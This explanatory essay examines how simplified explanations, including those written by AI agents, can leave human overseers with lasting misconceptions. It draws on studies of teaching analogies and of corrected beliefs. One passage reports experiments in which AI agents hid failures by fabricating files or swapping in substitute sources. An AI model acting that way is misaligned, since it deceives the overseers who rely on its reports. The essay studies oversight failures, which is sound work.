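# AI Simplifications and Lasting Misconceptions in Human Oversight

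## The problem and the terms needed to discuss it

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) is the practice of having people watch what an AI system does and step in when something goes wrong. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes it as deliberate activity that aims to reduce risk, and says that an overseer needs enough understanding to recognize when to intervene and enough control to do so. An engineer can provide control with a stop button, but understanding is harder to provide. The people in charge often cannot follow everything a system did, or why, so they judge from a simplified explanation, which in many cases an AI has written.

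Teachers have worked under the same constraint for much longer. Explaining electricity as flowing water gives pupils a first grasp of it, but education research has found that such simple models and analogies can also leave them with wrong beliefs, some of which persist after correction. This finding may not carry over to people who approve an AI's work. If it does, they may misjudge that work in ways that taking more care would not prevent.

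### Who the overseers are

An overseer is a person who must approve, reject or correct an AI system's output. Many overseers are users of AI agents, which are programs that carry out a task in many steps, running commands and changing files as they go. Agents often stop to ask the user for permission. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) points out that this gives one person two jobs, getting the work done and supervising it. Other overseers are raters, who compare or score a model's answers so that a developer can train the model on their verdicts. Some raters are paid, but an ordinary user who clicks a thumbs-up can have a similar effect. OpenAI reported that an April 2025 update to ChatGPT used such clicks as an additional reward signal. Other overseers are officials and professionals, such as a hospital compliance officer, who oversee a system because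 the law or their employer requires it.

Few of these people are experts in everything they judge, and long experience in a neighbouring field does not make up for the missing expertise. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 software developers, most with seven or more years of programming experience, about how they supervise coding agents. One had just shipped a feature in Go, a programming language the developer had not known a month earlier, and said: "I reviewed every line and they looked legit." Ferris and Bonilla (2026), in *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software*, describe a woman without software training who ran a healthcare platform that coding agents had built. She could check whether a page worked by opening it, but she had to rely on automatic monitors and reports to know whether a backup was usable.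 One report's pass rate left out any check that had not returned a result.

The most obvious reason overseers rely on explanations is the volume of AI output. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of these, 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code, and half said they sometimes approved code they did not fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. These figures are self-reports from volunteers, so they are a rough guide at best.

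*Agentic process evidence* (2026) observes that reviewers also have nobody to question after an agent's session ends, whereas they could once question the colleague who made a change. The paper cites a figure from Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, who wrote in April 2026 that AI generates 75% of the company's new code and that engineers approve it. Reviewers are left with the agent's plan, its summary of changes, and perhaps its reasoning trace, the step-by-step text that a model produces before its answer. Several developers interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues treated the plan as an accurate account of what the agent had done, and checked the plan because checking the code took too much effort.

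### Simplifications, misconceptions and confidence

A simplification is an explanation that leaves out or replaces part of what it explains so that a non-expert can follow it. This is fine in itself. For example, a metro map shows passengers which train to take but distorts distances, which does most of them no harm. An explanation's scope is the set of questions it can be used to answer correctly. Problems arise when someone relies on the explanation outside that scope.

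Fidelity is how closely an explanation matches what it explains, so the term is ambiguous unless the thing being explained is specified. A summary of a medical record may match the record. A list of the factors that raise a patient's risk score may match the model's behaviour, meaning that changing those factors changes the score. A reasoning trace may or may not match the process that produced the answer. High fidelity in one of these respects does not guarantee it in another. A developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues that an agent was wrong about its own reasons about 10% of the time, and that its confident tone did not indicate when.

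A misconception is a wrong belief about how something works that leads to predictable errors. Someone who merely lacks a fact will often notice the gap and then ask or guess, but someone with a misconception already has an answer and gets the same kind of case wrong each time. A misconception is durable if it still affects a person's judgments after they have received correct information, or after its source is gone.

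Over-reliance means accepting an AI's output when it is wrong. Calibration is the match between how confident people are and how often they are right. An overseer who reports 80% confidence in each of a hundred verdicts is well calibrated if about eighty of them are correct. Researchers can measure calibration by asking people to rate their confidence in each verdict. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used a scale from 0 to 100.

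### Training from human feedback, consultancy and debate

When raters' verdicts train a model, the usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or training from human feedback for short. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) sets out the standard procedure. A model produces two candidate answers, y₁ and y₂, to the same input x, and a person picks the better one. Developers then fit a second model, the reward model r, to predict such choices:

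P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns a difference in scores into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of two points gives about 88%. In the last step, an optimisation algorithm adjusts the first model so that its answers score higher.

Training uses comparisons between answers because nobody can write down exactly what people want from an answer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on the method, therefore calls preference data a proxy. The reward model receives the choices without the reasons behind them, so a choice based on a misconception counts as much as one based on knowledge.

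Much of the experimental work on non-expert overseers comes from research on scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Researchers call the overseer a judge and compare two protocols. In consultancy, one adviser argues for one answer, right or wrong, and the judge may ask questions before deciding. In debate, two advisers argue for opposite answers to the judge. Carro and colleagues use consultancy as a stand-in for supervision in training from human feedback, where the rater hears only one side. Experiments comparing debate with consultancy have had mixed results.

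### A chain of four links

With these terms the worry takes the form of a chain:

1. The explanation omits something.
2. The overseer takes the simple picture for the whole.
3. The belief lasts.
4. A later verdict fails on a case where the omitted part matters.

Each link needs its own evidence, because any of them can fail. An overseer may know that a summary is a simplification. A false belief may fade within a week, or it may last for years in someone who never meets a case that exposes it. Even if each link held 70% of the time, given that the previous ones had held, all four would hold only about 24% of the time.

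Each link also requires a different kind of evidence. The first can be checked by comparing the explanation with the thing it explains. *Waypoint* (2026), which presents a planning tool for coding agents, gives the example of a list of steps that shows the reviewer what the agent intends to do but not which steps rest on guesses about the existing code. The second link requires testing the person, and approval is not enough. Engineers approved 82% of the plans that an earlier tool, HULA, successfully generated, but *Waypoint* notes that approval alone does not establish how carefully anyone read or understood a plan. To show the third link, that a belief lasts, a researcher has to ask again after some time or after a correction. The fourth requires verdicts on cases where the omitted part decides the answer, preferably compared with the verdicts of similar people who received a fuller explanation.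 A study of students who cling to a wrong model of electricity is therefore relevant to the third link but not the fourth.

### Deception, random error and inattention

Overseers can fail for other reasons, such as deliberate deception, which call for other remedies. Mitchell and colleagues point to experiments in which agents hid a failure by fabricating files or by substituting sources for ones they could not reach. An auditor can catch this by comparing the agent's report with the log of its actions. But a simplification may contain no false sentences, so a checker reading it line by line would pass it. Though a deceptive system could exploit an overseer's misconceptions, an honest system's simplifications can also create misconceptions that cause oversight to fail.

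A misconception also differs from random error in the AI's output. Running the AI again or asking a second system will often reveal an occasional random error. A misconception is held by the overseer and biases their verdicts in the same direction in the same kind of case. Colleagues who have read the same explanation may well share the misconception, and then a majority vote among them won't correct the error.

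Inattention is the easiest to confuse with misconception, since both lead overseers to approve something they should have stopped. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers of the company's coding agent. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more requests. Anthropic was making the case for replacing these requests with an automatic check, and the testers were not working on their own projects, so the overall rate may be lower than in real work. The decline within a session is stronger evidence of inattention, because people do not forget over an afternoon which commands are dangerous.

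According to the same page, users approve 97% of permission requests but reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes, which suggests that they do read the plans. Rest and fewer interruptions should help a tired reviewer, but they do little for one who has studied a plan closely and misunderstood it.

### A hypothetical panel

In a hypothetical case, a hospital appoints a panel of laypeople to approve or reject treatment proposals from an AI. Before they begin, the AI explains that blood vessels work like household pipes, in that less fluid gets through a narrow one than a wide one. (Medical educators have studied how this analogy affects students.) The explanation omits that vessels stretch and recoil with each heartbeat and can stiffen with age and disease.

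The panel reviews 100 proposals. The right decision on 80 of them depends only on the width of a vessel, and the panel judges 76 of these (95%) correctly. The right decision on the other 20 depends on flexibility, and the panel judges 8 of these (40%) correctly. Its overall accuracy is 84%, and a hospital manager who saw only that figure might well be satisfied.

Members who knew nothing about flexibility and tossed a coin would get about half of those cases right. The panel gets only 40% right, as one would expect if its members were applying a misconception fairly consistently.

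Now suppose that the hospital begins to treat more elderly patients, so that half of the proposals depend on flexibility. Out of 100 proposals, the panel now gets 47.5 right on width and 20 on flexibility. Its accuracy falls to 67.5%, even though its members know as much as before and work as carefully. In general, if f is the share of flexibility cases, accuracy in per cent is 95 − 55f, so overall accuracy depends on the caseload as much as on the panel. A trial run with only width cases would have put accuracy at 95%.

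The members' own confidence would not be a warning sign either. If they reported 84% confidence in every verdict, they would look perfectly calibrated on the original caseload but would be 44 percentage points too confident on flexibility cases.

### What the EU AI Act requires

European law calls for the kind of understanding that this panel lacks. The EU AI Act, as reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations, interpret its output correctly, override or stop it, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a system's output automatically or too much. Under the Act's Article 26, as reproduced on the Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers, the organisations that use such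 systems, must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

Article 14 requires providers to make correct interpretation possible, but it contains no test of whether an overseer interprets correctly. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) lists effective oversight among the requirements that traditional compliance testing cannot easily address. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of automation bias.

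None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force six days earlier. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI inside products that EU safety law already regulates.

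## Predicting which misconceptions a simplification will cause

To predict an overseer's misconceptions, we have to assume that simplifications mislead people in regular ways. Research on medical students suggests that they do. *Multiple Analogies for Complex Concepts* (Spiro, Feltovich and colleagues, 1988) collects students' errors about the heart and circulation and sorts them by how an analogy contributed to each. It calls such analogies reductive because the student's whole understanding of a subject shrinks to the part the analogy covers.

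They thought analogies were useful for beginners. Problems arise later, when a student has to apply the knowledge to real cases. Overseers have less time to make that transition, since they may get the beginner's explanation and the real case on the same afternoon.

### Eight ways an analogy misleads

The pipe analogy that misled the hypothetical hospital panel is common in teaching. It conveys well that resistance to flow depends mainly on a vessel's radius. But because pipes are rigid and the pressure in them is steady, it leaves out two other kinds of opposition to flow, one related to the stretchiness of the vessels and one to the inertia of the blood, which the heart has to accelerate at every beat. Although students were usually taught all this, many still ignored the extra opposition or treated it as resistance. They thought stretchiness matters because a stretchy vessel can change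 its radius, and they confused the density of blood, which affects inertia, with its viscosity, which affects resistance. Spiro and colleagues call the rigidity of pipes an *indirectly misleading property*.

The pipe analogy also has a *missing property*. Nobody needs to think about the acceleration of water in a system with constant pressure, so students left acceleration out when they explained blood pressure.

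Two more of the eight come from muscle. If a researcher stretches a single fibre of skeletal muscle, the force it can produce rises, levels off and then falls. The output of a living heart also rises and levels off as the heart fills with more blood (Starling's relationship), but it does not then fall. Students, physicians and some medical textbooks added the fall. This *export* of a feature that the topic does not have led to a wrong theory of heart failure, in which the heart fills too much, overstretches and loses its force. According to Spiro and colleagues, the heart weakens because the mechanisms that activate its muscle break down, and it enlarges in response.

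Students overlooked activation partly because they assumed that heart muscle works like skeletal muscle. Skeletal fibres always work at full activation, so activation never explains a difference between them, but activation varies in heart muscle. Full activation is therefore a *directly misleading property*, an inconspicuous feature that students carried over unchanged to heart muscle.

The next analogy came from the students themselves, who often compared a failing heart to a saggy, overstretched balloon. Both get bigger and lose force. The analogy describes these surface features but not their cause, and students supplied a convenient one, that stretching had ruined the heart just as it ruins a balloon. The description is also partly inaccurate, since a slack balloon has floppy walls while the walls of an enlarged heart bear more tension.

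Soap bubbles illustrate the *wrong level of magnification*. When a small bubble connects to a large one, the small one empties into it. The small air sacs of the lung don't do this, because the lung secretes a substance that lowers surface tension. To understand the difference, a student has to look closely at the wall of a bubble, which has two layers with fluid between them. The usual picture of two whole bubbles joined by a tube is too coarse to show these layers.

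The last two ways involve single words. In physiology "compliance" means the stretchiness of a vessel, which smooths the flow of blood between beats. Students drew on the *everyday meaning of a technical term* and imagined vessels giving way under the rush of blood, or obeying orders from the nervous system. Teachers also loosely describe the phase between beats, when stretched arteries recoil and push the blood along, as "run-off" or "drainage". Because of the *connotations of non-technical language*, students thought of that phase as passive seepage. Talk of blood "pooling" in the veins led them to treat veins as reservoirs separate from the circulation.

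One analogy can do several of these things at once. Teachers compare the force-producing parts of a muscle fibre to a rowing crew. This wrongly suggests that the parts all pull in unison and can get tangled like oars, and it leaves out everything to do with the fibre's width.

### Why students who knew better still went wrong

Spiro and colleagues stress that the students did not believe blood vessels were rigid. If asked directly, the students would presumably have said that vessels stretch. But they still took from the plumbing analogy the idea that resistance is the only thing that opposes flow, a conclusion that depends on vessels being rigid.

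A wrong property is more likely to survive intact when nobody notices it. Students adjusted, at least in name, for the flexibility of vessels because it is obvious, but they never considered whether the heart differed from skeletal muscle in its activation level, which is not. An overseer may therefore state every limitation of an explanation correctly and still reach the conclusion that the uncorrected explanation implies.

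### Why the analogies aroused no suspicion

The borrowed muscle curve is the best case for studying acceptance, since students mostly adopted it without a teacher's help and showed no sign of finding it controversial. Spiro and colleagues list eight supports for it. The volume of a heart resembles the length of a fibre, and the two graphs have a similar shape. Each resemblance makes the other look more meaningful. Students also tend to assume that a whole behaves like its parts, and that all muscles are alike because they share a name. The analogy is also convenient, because it reuses a mechanism they have already learned and seems to explain a well-known clinical sign, the enlarged heart. Because they neglect activation, they miss the fact that might have made them reject the analogy. Finally, the number of supports itself makes the analogy seem right.

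Several of these supports are the same resemblance counted more than once. A reader may take an explanation's coherence as independent confirmation, even though every piece came from the same analogy. Readers can make the same mistake with an AI's explanation of its own work.

Spiro and colleagues report that misconceptions occurred even when teachers and textbooks stated where an analogy breaks down, and that over time "the analogical core is what is retained". They recommend adding further analogies that correct the first.

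### What the medical evidence can support

The paper catalogues misconceptions much better than it measures them. Its examples come from open-ended discussions with students, in studies that mostly had other purposes, and it refers readers elsewhere for methods and detailed results. It gives no figure for how many students held each misconception. More seriously, it reports no comparison group that learned the same physiology without the analogy. Students might ignore the opposition that comes from inertia even without the plumbing analogy, because the idea is difficult. The report about caveats has the same weakness, because nobody compared students who received the warnings with students who did not.

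Learners may also contribute as much to a misconception as the analogy does. *Learning, Teaching and Testing for Complex Conceptual Understanding* (Feltovich, Spiro and Coulson, 1991) describes a general "reductive bias", which includes treating a partial analogy as exact and treating a changing process as static. Even without an analogy, students can mistake an increase in the heart's output, which is a rate of flow, for an increase in the volume of blood. Some who did so concluded that pressure in the veins must rise, when it actually falls. *Cognitive Flexibility Theory* (Spiro, Coulson and colleagues, 1988) traces such habits partly to introductory teaching in general, which presents clear examples and leaves out the exceptions.

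The eight types are therefore a good guide to where misconceptions may occur. Testing whether a particular analogy causes a particular error requires experiments in which different people reason with different analogies.

### Electricity as water or as a crowd

Gentner and Gentner (1983), in *Flowing Waters or Teeming Crowds*, ran experiments to test whether people who talk about electricity as if it were water also reason about it that way or only borrow the words. Before collecting any answers, they worked out which problems each analogy should make easy or hard.

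The problems concerned simple circuits. The current I through a resistor equals the voltage V divided by the resistance R:

I = V / R

Participants compared a circuit with one battery and one resistor to circuits with two batteries or two resistors, arranged in series (one after the other) or in parallel (side by side). In the water analogy, a battery is a raised tank and a resistor is a narrow stretch of pipe. In the crowd analogy, a resistor is a gate that people or animals must pass through, but the battery has no very natural counterpart.

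| Circuit | Current compared with the simple circuit | Reasoning from water | Reasoning from a crowd |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two batteries in series | Double | Right: stacked tanks double the height of the water, and so the pressure | Right: more push, more flow |
| Two batteries in parallel | The same | Right: tanks side by side leave the height unchanged | Hard to picture |
| Two resistors in series | Half | Right: two obstacles, less flow | Right: two gates in a row |
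| Two resistors in parallel | Double | Often wrong: two obstacles, so less flow | Right: two gates side by side let twice as many through |

In the first experiment, 36 high school and college students answered the questions and then described how they had thought about electricity. Seven had consistently used a fluid analogy and understood how water behaves, and eight had consistently used a moving-objects analogy. As predicted, the fluid group did better on batteries than on resistors, and the moving-objects group did better on resistors. This difference in pattern was statistically significant, and a general difference in ability could not easily explain it, since each group was better at one of the topics. Still, the comparison included only 15 of the 36 participants, and they had chosen their own analogies.

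One interview gives slight evidence that the choice of analogy causes people to reach different conclusions. One person reasoned from water that splitting a pipe in two would reduce the current. When the experimenter suggested thinking of a crowd instead, the same person quickly concluded that two gates would let twice as many people through.

The second experiment taught 18 students one of three analogies: water from a tank, water driven by a pump, or a crowd of mice urged on by a loudspeaker. The results fit the prediction about resistors fairly well. Students in the crowd group answered 93% of the time that two parallel resistors would carry at least as much current as one, compared with 63% in the two water groups. This scoring was generous because it accepted "the same" when the right answer is "more". On a second task that counted only "more", the figures were 71% for the crowd, 50%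 for the pump and 40% for the tank, but the differences were not significant.

The prediction about batteries failed. The tank group should have excelled at parallel batteries but got only 40% of the comparisons right, against 64% for the crowd group. Gentner and Gentner then tested what the students believed about tanks, and the tank group scored 35% on questions about water flow. These students could hardly apply a distinction to electricity that they did not understand in water. This explains why the tank group did badly, but not why the crowd group did so well. In the first experiment, the comparison had included only those users of the water analogy who understood water.

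Predicting an overseer's errors requires knowing what the overseer believes about the familiar thing in a comparison. An AI that compares a database to a filing cabinet will mislead someone who has never used a filing cabinet in ways that studying real filing cabinets would not reveal.

### Two tests with a comparison group

A variable is a name that a program uses for a piece of data. In *Variables in Practice*, van der Werf, Zhang and colleagues (2023) examined online courses and found that introductory programming courses often describe a variable as a box. A real box can hold two things at once, but a variable loses its first value when it is given a second.

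*Thinking out of the Box* (Hermans, Swidan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether describing a variable as a box causes the expected error. At a science museum in Amsterdam, 496 visitors, 322 of them children, were randomly assigned to a short lesson that described a variable either as a box or as a label attached to a value. Because the groups differed only in the metaphor, this is a better test of cause than anything in the medical research.

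The box helped with simple questions. When a program gave a variable the value 4 and then changed it by 2, 80.3% of the box group knew the result, compared with 72.2% of the label group. The label group did better when a program set *a* to 10, set *b* to 20 and then set *a* to *b*. Only 16.0% of the box group knew what *a* now was, compared with 26.6% of the label group. When a program set a name to "Karl" and then to "Hassan", the box group was significantly more likely to think the variable held both, and some wrote "KarlHassan".

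The prediction was only partly right. When the values were numbers, hardly anyone thought that a variable held two of them. Many people instead added the values and answered 30 in the example with *a* and *b*. Hermans and colleagues suspect that earlier questions, which did call for addition, prompted this. The analogy indicated roughly where people would go wrong but did not fully determine their answers.

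*Unlocking Scientific Concepts* (Shao, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reports a smaller experiment on analogies written by an AI. Chinese high school students received textbook passages on four topics they had not yet studied, and half of them also received analogies by GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Each group produced 22 valid test papers. The analogies improved accuracy in biology but made no clear difference in physics.

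On one question about the immune system, the students with the analogy did 27 percentage points worse, a difference of about six people. The textbook explained that certain cells, such as B cells, recognize foreign substances and that plasma cells then release antibodies. The analogy covered only the release of antibodies. Some students concluded that plasma cells do the recognizing, a mistake one would expect from an analogy that leaves out recognition. A gap that large on one question out of twenty could be chance, but the specific wrong answer makes chance less likely. In interviews, two students from the analogy group said they read the analogy first and did not go back to the textbook if the answer seemed clear.

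The researchers had classed this analogy as correct, but 14 of the first 30 analogies that GPT-4o produced contained errors. Newer models probably make fewer errors, but greater accuracy would not prevent misconceptions caused by omissions. The students with analogies were also more confident in both subjects, and confidence had at most a negligible correlation with accuracy in both groups.

### When analogies help

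Analogies have benefits that a list of medical errors leaves out. In four experiments reported in *Use of Analogy in Learning Scientific Concepts*, Donnelly and McDaniel (1993) taught people scientific concepts either literally or through an analogy, then gave them multiple-choice questions. Those who read the analogy did worse on basic details but better on inference questions, and the pattern was strong among science novices. Overseers need to draw inferences from an explanation more often than they need to repeat it, so these results favour giving them analogies.

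The loss of detail may also be avoidable. McDaniel and Donnelly found in *Learning with Analogy and Elaborative Interrogation* that highlighting key words in a text that contained an analogy brought factual learning back to about the level of the literal text. Donnelly reported in an earlier dissertation, *Does analogy enhance comprehension of scientific concepts?* (1990), that the gap between basic and inferential knowledge disappeared when learners had to match the familiar subject to the new one themselves.

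Other results are less clear. *The Use of Analogies in Learning Scientific Concepts in Psychology* mentions a 1987 study by Halpern that found no advantage for analogies on inferential questions. It also cites a 1988 study by Vosniadou and Schommer, which found that analogies did not necessarily lead people to draw more inferences, but did not lead to more wrong ones either. The finding on wrong inferences is the most direct evidence against this section's concern that simplifications cause misconceptions.

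The researchers' choice of questions can explain most of the differences between these results. As with the hospital panel, a good average can hide errors on the few questions that depend on what the analogy leaves out. The box lesson improved answers to questions about a single value but worsened some answers to questions about two values.

In their 2021 review *Teaching by Analogy*, Gray and Holyoak set out conditions under which analogies help. The learner should understand the familiar subject well, and the teacher should explain fully which parts correspond. The analogy should share the topic's causal structure, and the presentation should not overload the learner, for example by making them hold two systems in memory at once. Gray and Holyoak compare a cell to a restaurant kitchen, where cooks prepare dishes as ribosomes produce proteins. They consider the comparison valuable if the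 teacher recognizes its shortcomings, such as the fact that kitchens do not reproduce by splitting in two. They also warn that analogies may harm less able students.

Their review describes experiments by Gick and Holyoak in which students tried to work out how a doctor could destroy a tumour with rays without harming healthy tissue. About 10% found the solution unaided. Roughly another 30% found it after reading a story about a general who divides his army among several roads, and a further 30% did so once the experimenters hinted that the story might help. Many people do not apply an analogy unless someone points it out. An analogy they do not apply can neither help nor mislead them, but an AI that offers an analogy as its explanation has already pointed it out.

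Gray and Holyoak also advise teachers to state an analogy's limits, but Spiro and colleagues say this is not enough. Both can be right, since a warning may reduce an error without eliminating it. The size of the benefit is unknown, because Gray and Holyoak cite no experiment for this advice and the medical research had no control group. A warning is easy to include, but it would be unwise to rely on it.

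### Questions to put to an AI's explanation

Spiro and colleagues intended their list to alert teachers and learners to hazards, and did not claim that it was complete. Their eight types translate into questions that someone can ask before an AI's explanation reaches an overseer:

1. Does the familiar thing have a property whose *consequences* do not hold for the real system, even if everyone knows that the property itself differs?
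2. Which important parts of the real system have no counterpart in the explanation?
3. Which features of the familiar thing have no counterpart in the real system?
4. Is there an inconspicuous property that differs between the two?
5. Does the explanation give a cause or only describe a pattern? If it only describes, what cause will the reader supply?
6. Would the reader have to look more closely than the explanation allows to see the important difference?
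7. Do any technical terms have a different everyday meaning?
8. Do any descriptive words suggest something false?

Whoever answers these questions needs to know the real system, so the overseer usually can't answer them alone. Each problem found should lead to a written prediction, with a case where the difference between the simplification and the real system matters and the wrong verdict the overseer is likely to reach. Without the expected verdict, almost any later mistake could seem to confirm the analysis.

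Suppose a clinic manager with no programming experience approves Python scripts that an AI agent writes. The agent explains a script that removes cancelled appointments from a list: "A variable is like a labelled box. The script sets `backup` to the appointment list, then deletes the cancelled appointments from `appointments`."

Question 4 exposes a problem with assuming that variables, like boxes, have separate contents, a property of boxes so ordinary that nobody mentions it. In Python, setting `backup` to the list only gives the same list a second name. If the list contains Ali, Bea and Cho, and the script deletes Bea, then Bea disappears from `backup` too. The prediction is that the manager will approve the script, believing that the clinic can restore the old list. The manager would correctly judge a script that handles single numbers. If `old_total` is set to `total`, which is 3, and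 `total` then becomes 2, `old_total` is still 3. A trial with numbers would therefore not reveal the misconception.

Now suppose the agent changes the script and reports that it "makes a copy of the list first", using Python's `copy` command for lists. Question 7 applies to the word "copy". In everyday use, a copy is independent of the original, so writing on a photocopy does not alter the document. Python's command creates a new list, but both lists contain the same records. Deleting Bea from `appointments` now leaves her in `backup`, as the manager expects. But if the script edits Ali's record to change a phone number, the number changes in both lists and the old one is lost. The manager should therefore correctly predict what happens when a script deletes appointments, but not when it edits them.

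Readers can also misunderstand a statistical term by taking it in its everyday sense. The agent reports that a new reminder message "significantly reduced missed appointments" across a chain of clinics. Of the 200,000 patients who received the old message, 5.0% missed their appointment, compared with 4.8% of the 200,000 who received the new one. If the messages were equally effective, a difference at least this large would occur by chance only about 0.3% of the time, so a statistician would call it significant, even though it amounts to two patients in a thousand. In a second trial with 200 patients per group, another message cuts missed appointments from 12% to 8%. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 18% of the time, so the agent correctly reports "no significant reduction". A manager who takes "significant" to mean "large" will probably pay for the first message and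 drop the second, although the second may be far more effective and deserves a larger trial.

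## Judging how long a misconception will last

Suppose a colleague tells the clinic manager that `backup` was only a second name for the appointment list, so the deleted appointments are gone. Even if the manager accepts this, they may still misjudge next month's scripts, because people can accept a correction and still reason from the belief it corrected. Psychologists have studied this for decades with beliefs unrelated to AI. Experiments on beliefs that people pick up from an AI are more recent, and most test people only minutes later.

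### The warehouse fire

The continued influence effect occurs when people keep using information they know has been retracted. In a classic experiment from *Memory and Discredited Information* (Johnson and Seifert, 1992), 64 students read a booklet of 13 short reports about a warehouse fire, one per page. For two of the three groups, the fifth report mentioned cans of oil paint and pressurized gas cylinders in a closet. A correction then said that the closet had been empty. One group read the correction on the next page and the other read it seven pages later. The control group read from the start that the closet was empty.

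The students later answered questions such as why the fire was so intense and why an insurer might refuse to pay. Those who read the correction right away gave an average of 4.0 answers consistent with carelessly stored paint and gas, compared with 3.5 for those who read it late and 1.3 for the control group. More than 90% of the students in each corrected group remembered the correction, and excluding the rest did not change the pattern.

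Students who read the correction immediately did no better than those who read it later, even though they had had little time to draw conclusions from the paint and gas. Johnson and Seifert therefore think that the effect doesn't come only from failing to revise earlier conclusions, and that people also return to discredited information after the correction. One reason they suggest is that readers look for causes, and paint and gas would explain the toxic fumes and explosions, while an empty closet would not.

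An overseer could be in the same position after an AI agent withdraws an explanation. The agent might blame a slow website on a full disk, then report that the disk was half empty. The website would still be slow, and the overseer might still approve a request for more storage.

The experiment does not show how much the correction helped, because no group read about the paint and gas without a correction. A false fact about one fire also differs from a misconception about how fires work. And some students may have doubted the correction, which can be reasonable when two reports conflict.

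### Why corrected beliefs return

After a correction, the false claim stays in memory and competes with it, according to a review by Ecker, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2022), *The Psychological Drivers of Misinformation Belief and its Resistance to Correction*. Researchers disagree about why people sometimes still rely on the false claim. One account is that they never properly connect the correction to the claim, so they only partly revise their understanding of the event. *The continued influence effect and situation models*, a more recent study, reports evidence for an account of this kind, in which people fail to update their mental model. The other account is that people store the correction adequately, but a later question brings the false claim to mind without the correction.

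On the second account, a claim can keep feeling familiar after a person has forgotten why it was wrong, so the effect should grow with time. Ecker and colleagues cite evidence that it grows with a longer delay before the test, with repetition of the claim, and with age. Brain-imaging studies fit the general idea of faulty retrieval but cast some doubt on the role of familiarity. Still, overseers probably do better on a quiz immediately after a correction than they would later.

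The review concludes that corrections reduce reliance on false information, often without eliminating it, and that the benefit can last several weeks but sometimes wears off sooner.

Some false claims also fade more easily than others. *Did he or didn't he*, a study of false allegations, notes that retracted allegations continued to affect impressions of people in some experiments but not in others. This may be because a retracted claim lingers when it fits with everything else a person has read. The cause of a fire, for example, fits with the rest of a report about the fire, whereas experiments on impressions often list unrelated things that someone did. If this is right, explanations from an AI should be relatively hard to dislodge, since a good explanation makes separate facts fit together.

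### Intuitions that survive an education

Some wrong beliefs last much longer than an experiment. Children see the sun move across the sky and conclude that it orbits the earth, then learn at school that it doesn't. In *Ghosts of Theories Past*, Shtulman and Valcarcel (2011) asked what happens to such early theories when people adopt scientific ones. They gave their answer in the title of their 2012 article, *Scientific knowledge suppresses but does not supplant earlier intuitions*.

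Scientific American describes an experiment in which 150 college students judged 200 statements from astronomy, evolution, genetics and other fields. Half of the statements agreed with early intuitions and half conflicted with them. "The moon orbits the earth" and "the earth orbits the sun" are both scientifically true, but only the first matches intuition. Students were slower and less accurate on the statements that conflicted with intuition. Occidental College's *science fact or fiction* quotes the article's conclusion that scientific knowledge serves to "mask, rather than replace, one's initial intuitions". Other researchers have found the same pattern in chemistry and geometry, and among high-school students.

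This is good evidence that a misconception can outlast years of correct teaching. It is weaker evidence that the misconception will change a carefully considered judgment, because the students answered quickly, and people can still answer correctly when they take their time. Overseers usually have time to think, although someone who approves dozens of requests in an afternoon may not use it.

The beliefs also differ in origin. An intuition about the sun forms in childhood and every sunrise seems to confirm it, while a belief taken from an analogy read this morning has had no such confirmation. An AI's simplification is therefore more likely to last if it agrees with something the overseer has believed since childhood.

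### Coherent theories or loose fragments

Education researchers disagree about what a misconception consists of, and the answer affects what a correction can achieve. Stella Vosniadou and Michelene Chi hold that many misconceptions belong to a coherent structure, while Andrea diSessa thinks people assemble them on the spot from loose fragments.

In *Mental Models of the Earth* (1992), Vosniadou and Brewer questioned 60 children about the shape of the earth. Some who had learned that it is round pictured a disc, or a hollow ball with people living on flat ground inside. According to Vosniadou, children fit the new fact into a theory they already have, in which the ground is flat and unsupported things fall. Chi attributes the problem to learners putting a concept in the wrong category. Students who think of electric current as a substance assume it can be stored and used up, and they interpret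 whatever they learn next accordingly.

On this view, correcting one error at a time achieves little, because learners reinterpret each correction to fit the rest of what they believe. Teaching has to change the underlying theory or category, and the errors that stem from it should then disappear together. Slotta and Chi (2006) found some support for this. Students learned more from a text about electric current if they had first learned about the general kind of process it belongs to.

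In *Toward an Epistemology of Physics* (1993), diSessa describes intuitive physics as a large collection of small ideas drawn from experience, such as that more effort produces more effect. Another is that closer means stronger, which is true of a campfire's heat but misleads people into thinking summer comes when the earth is nearest the sun. Each idea is useful in some situations, and the details of a problem determine which one comes to mind. A correction may therefore work immediately on one problem and have no effect on another that looks different. The remedy is to teach people when each idea applies.

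The two views predict different levels of consistency in people's errors, which researchers can test. Ioannides and Vosniadou (2002) questioned Greek children about force and could match most of the children to one of a few consistent meanings of the word. When diSessa, Gillespie and Esterly (2004) partly repeated the study with American students, they found much less consistency. The dispute continues, and the result depends partly on the questions and on how many contradictions a researcher will accept in a set of answers and still call it a theory.

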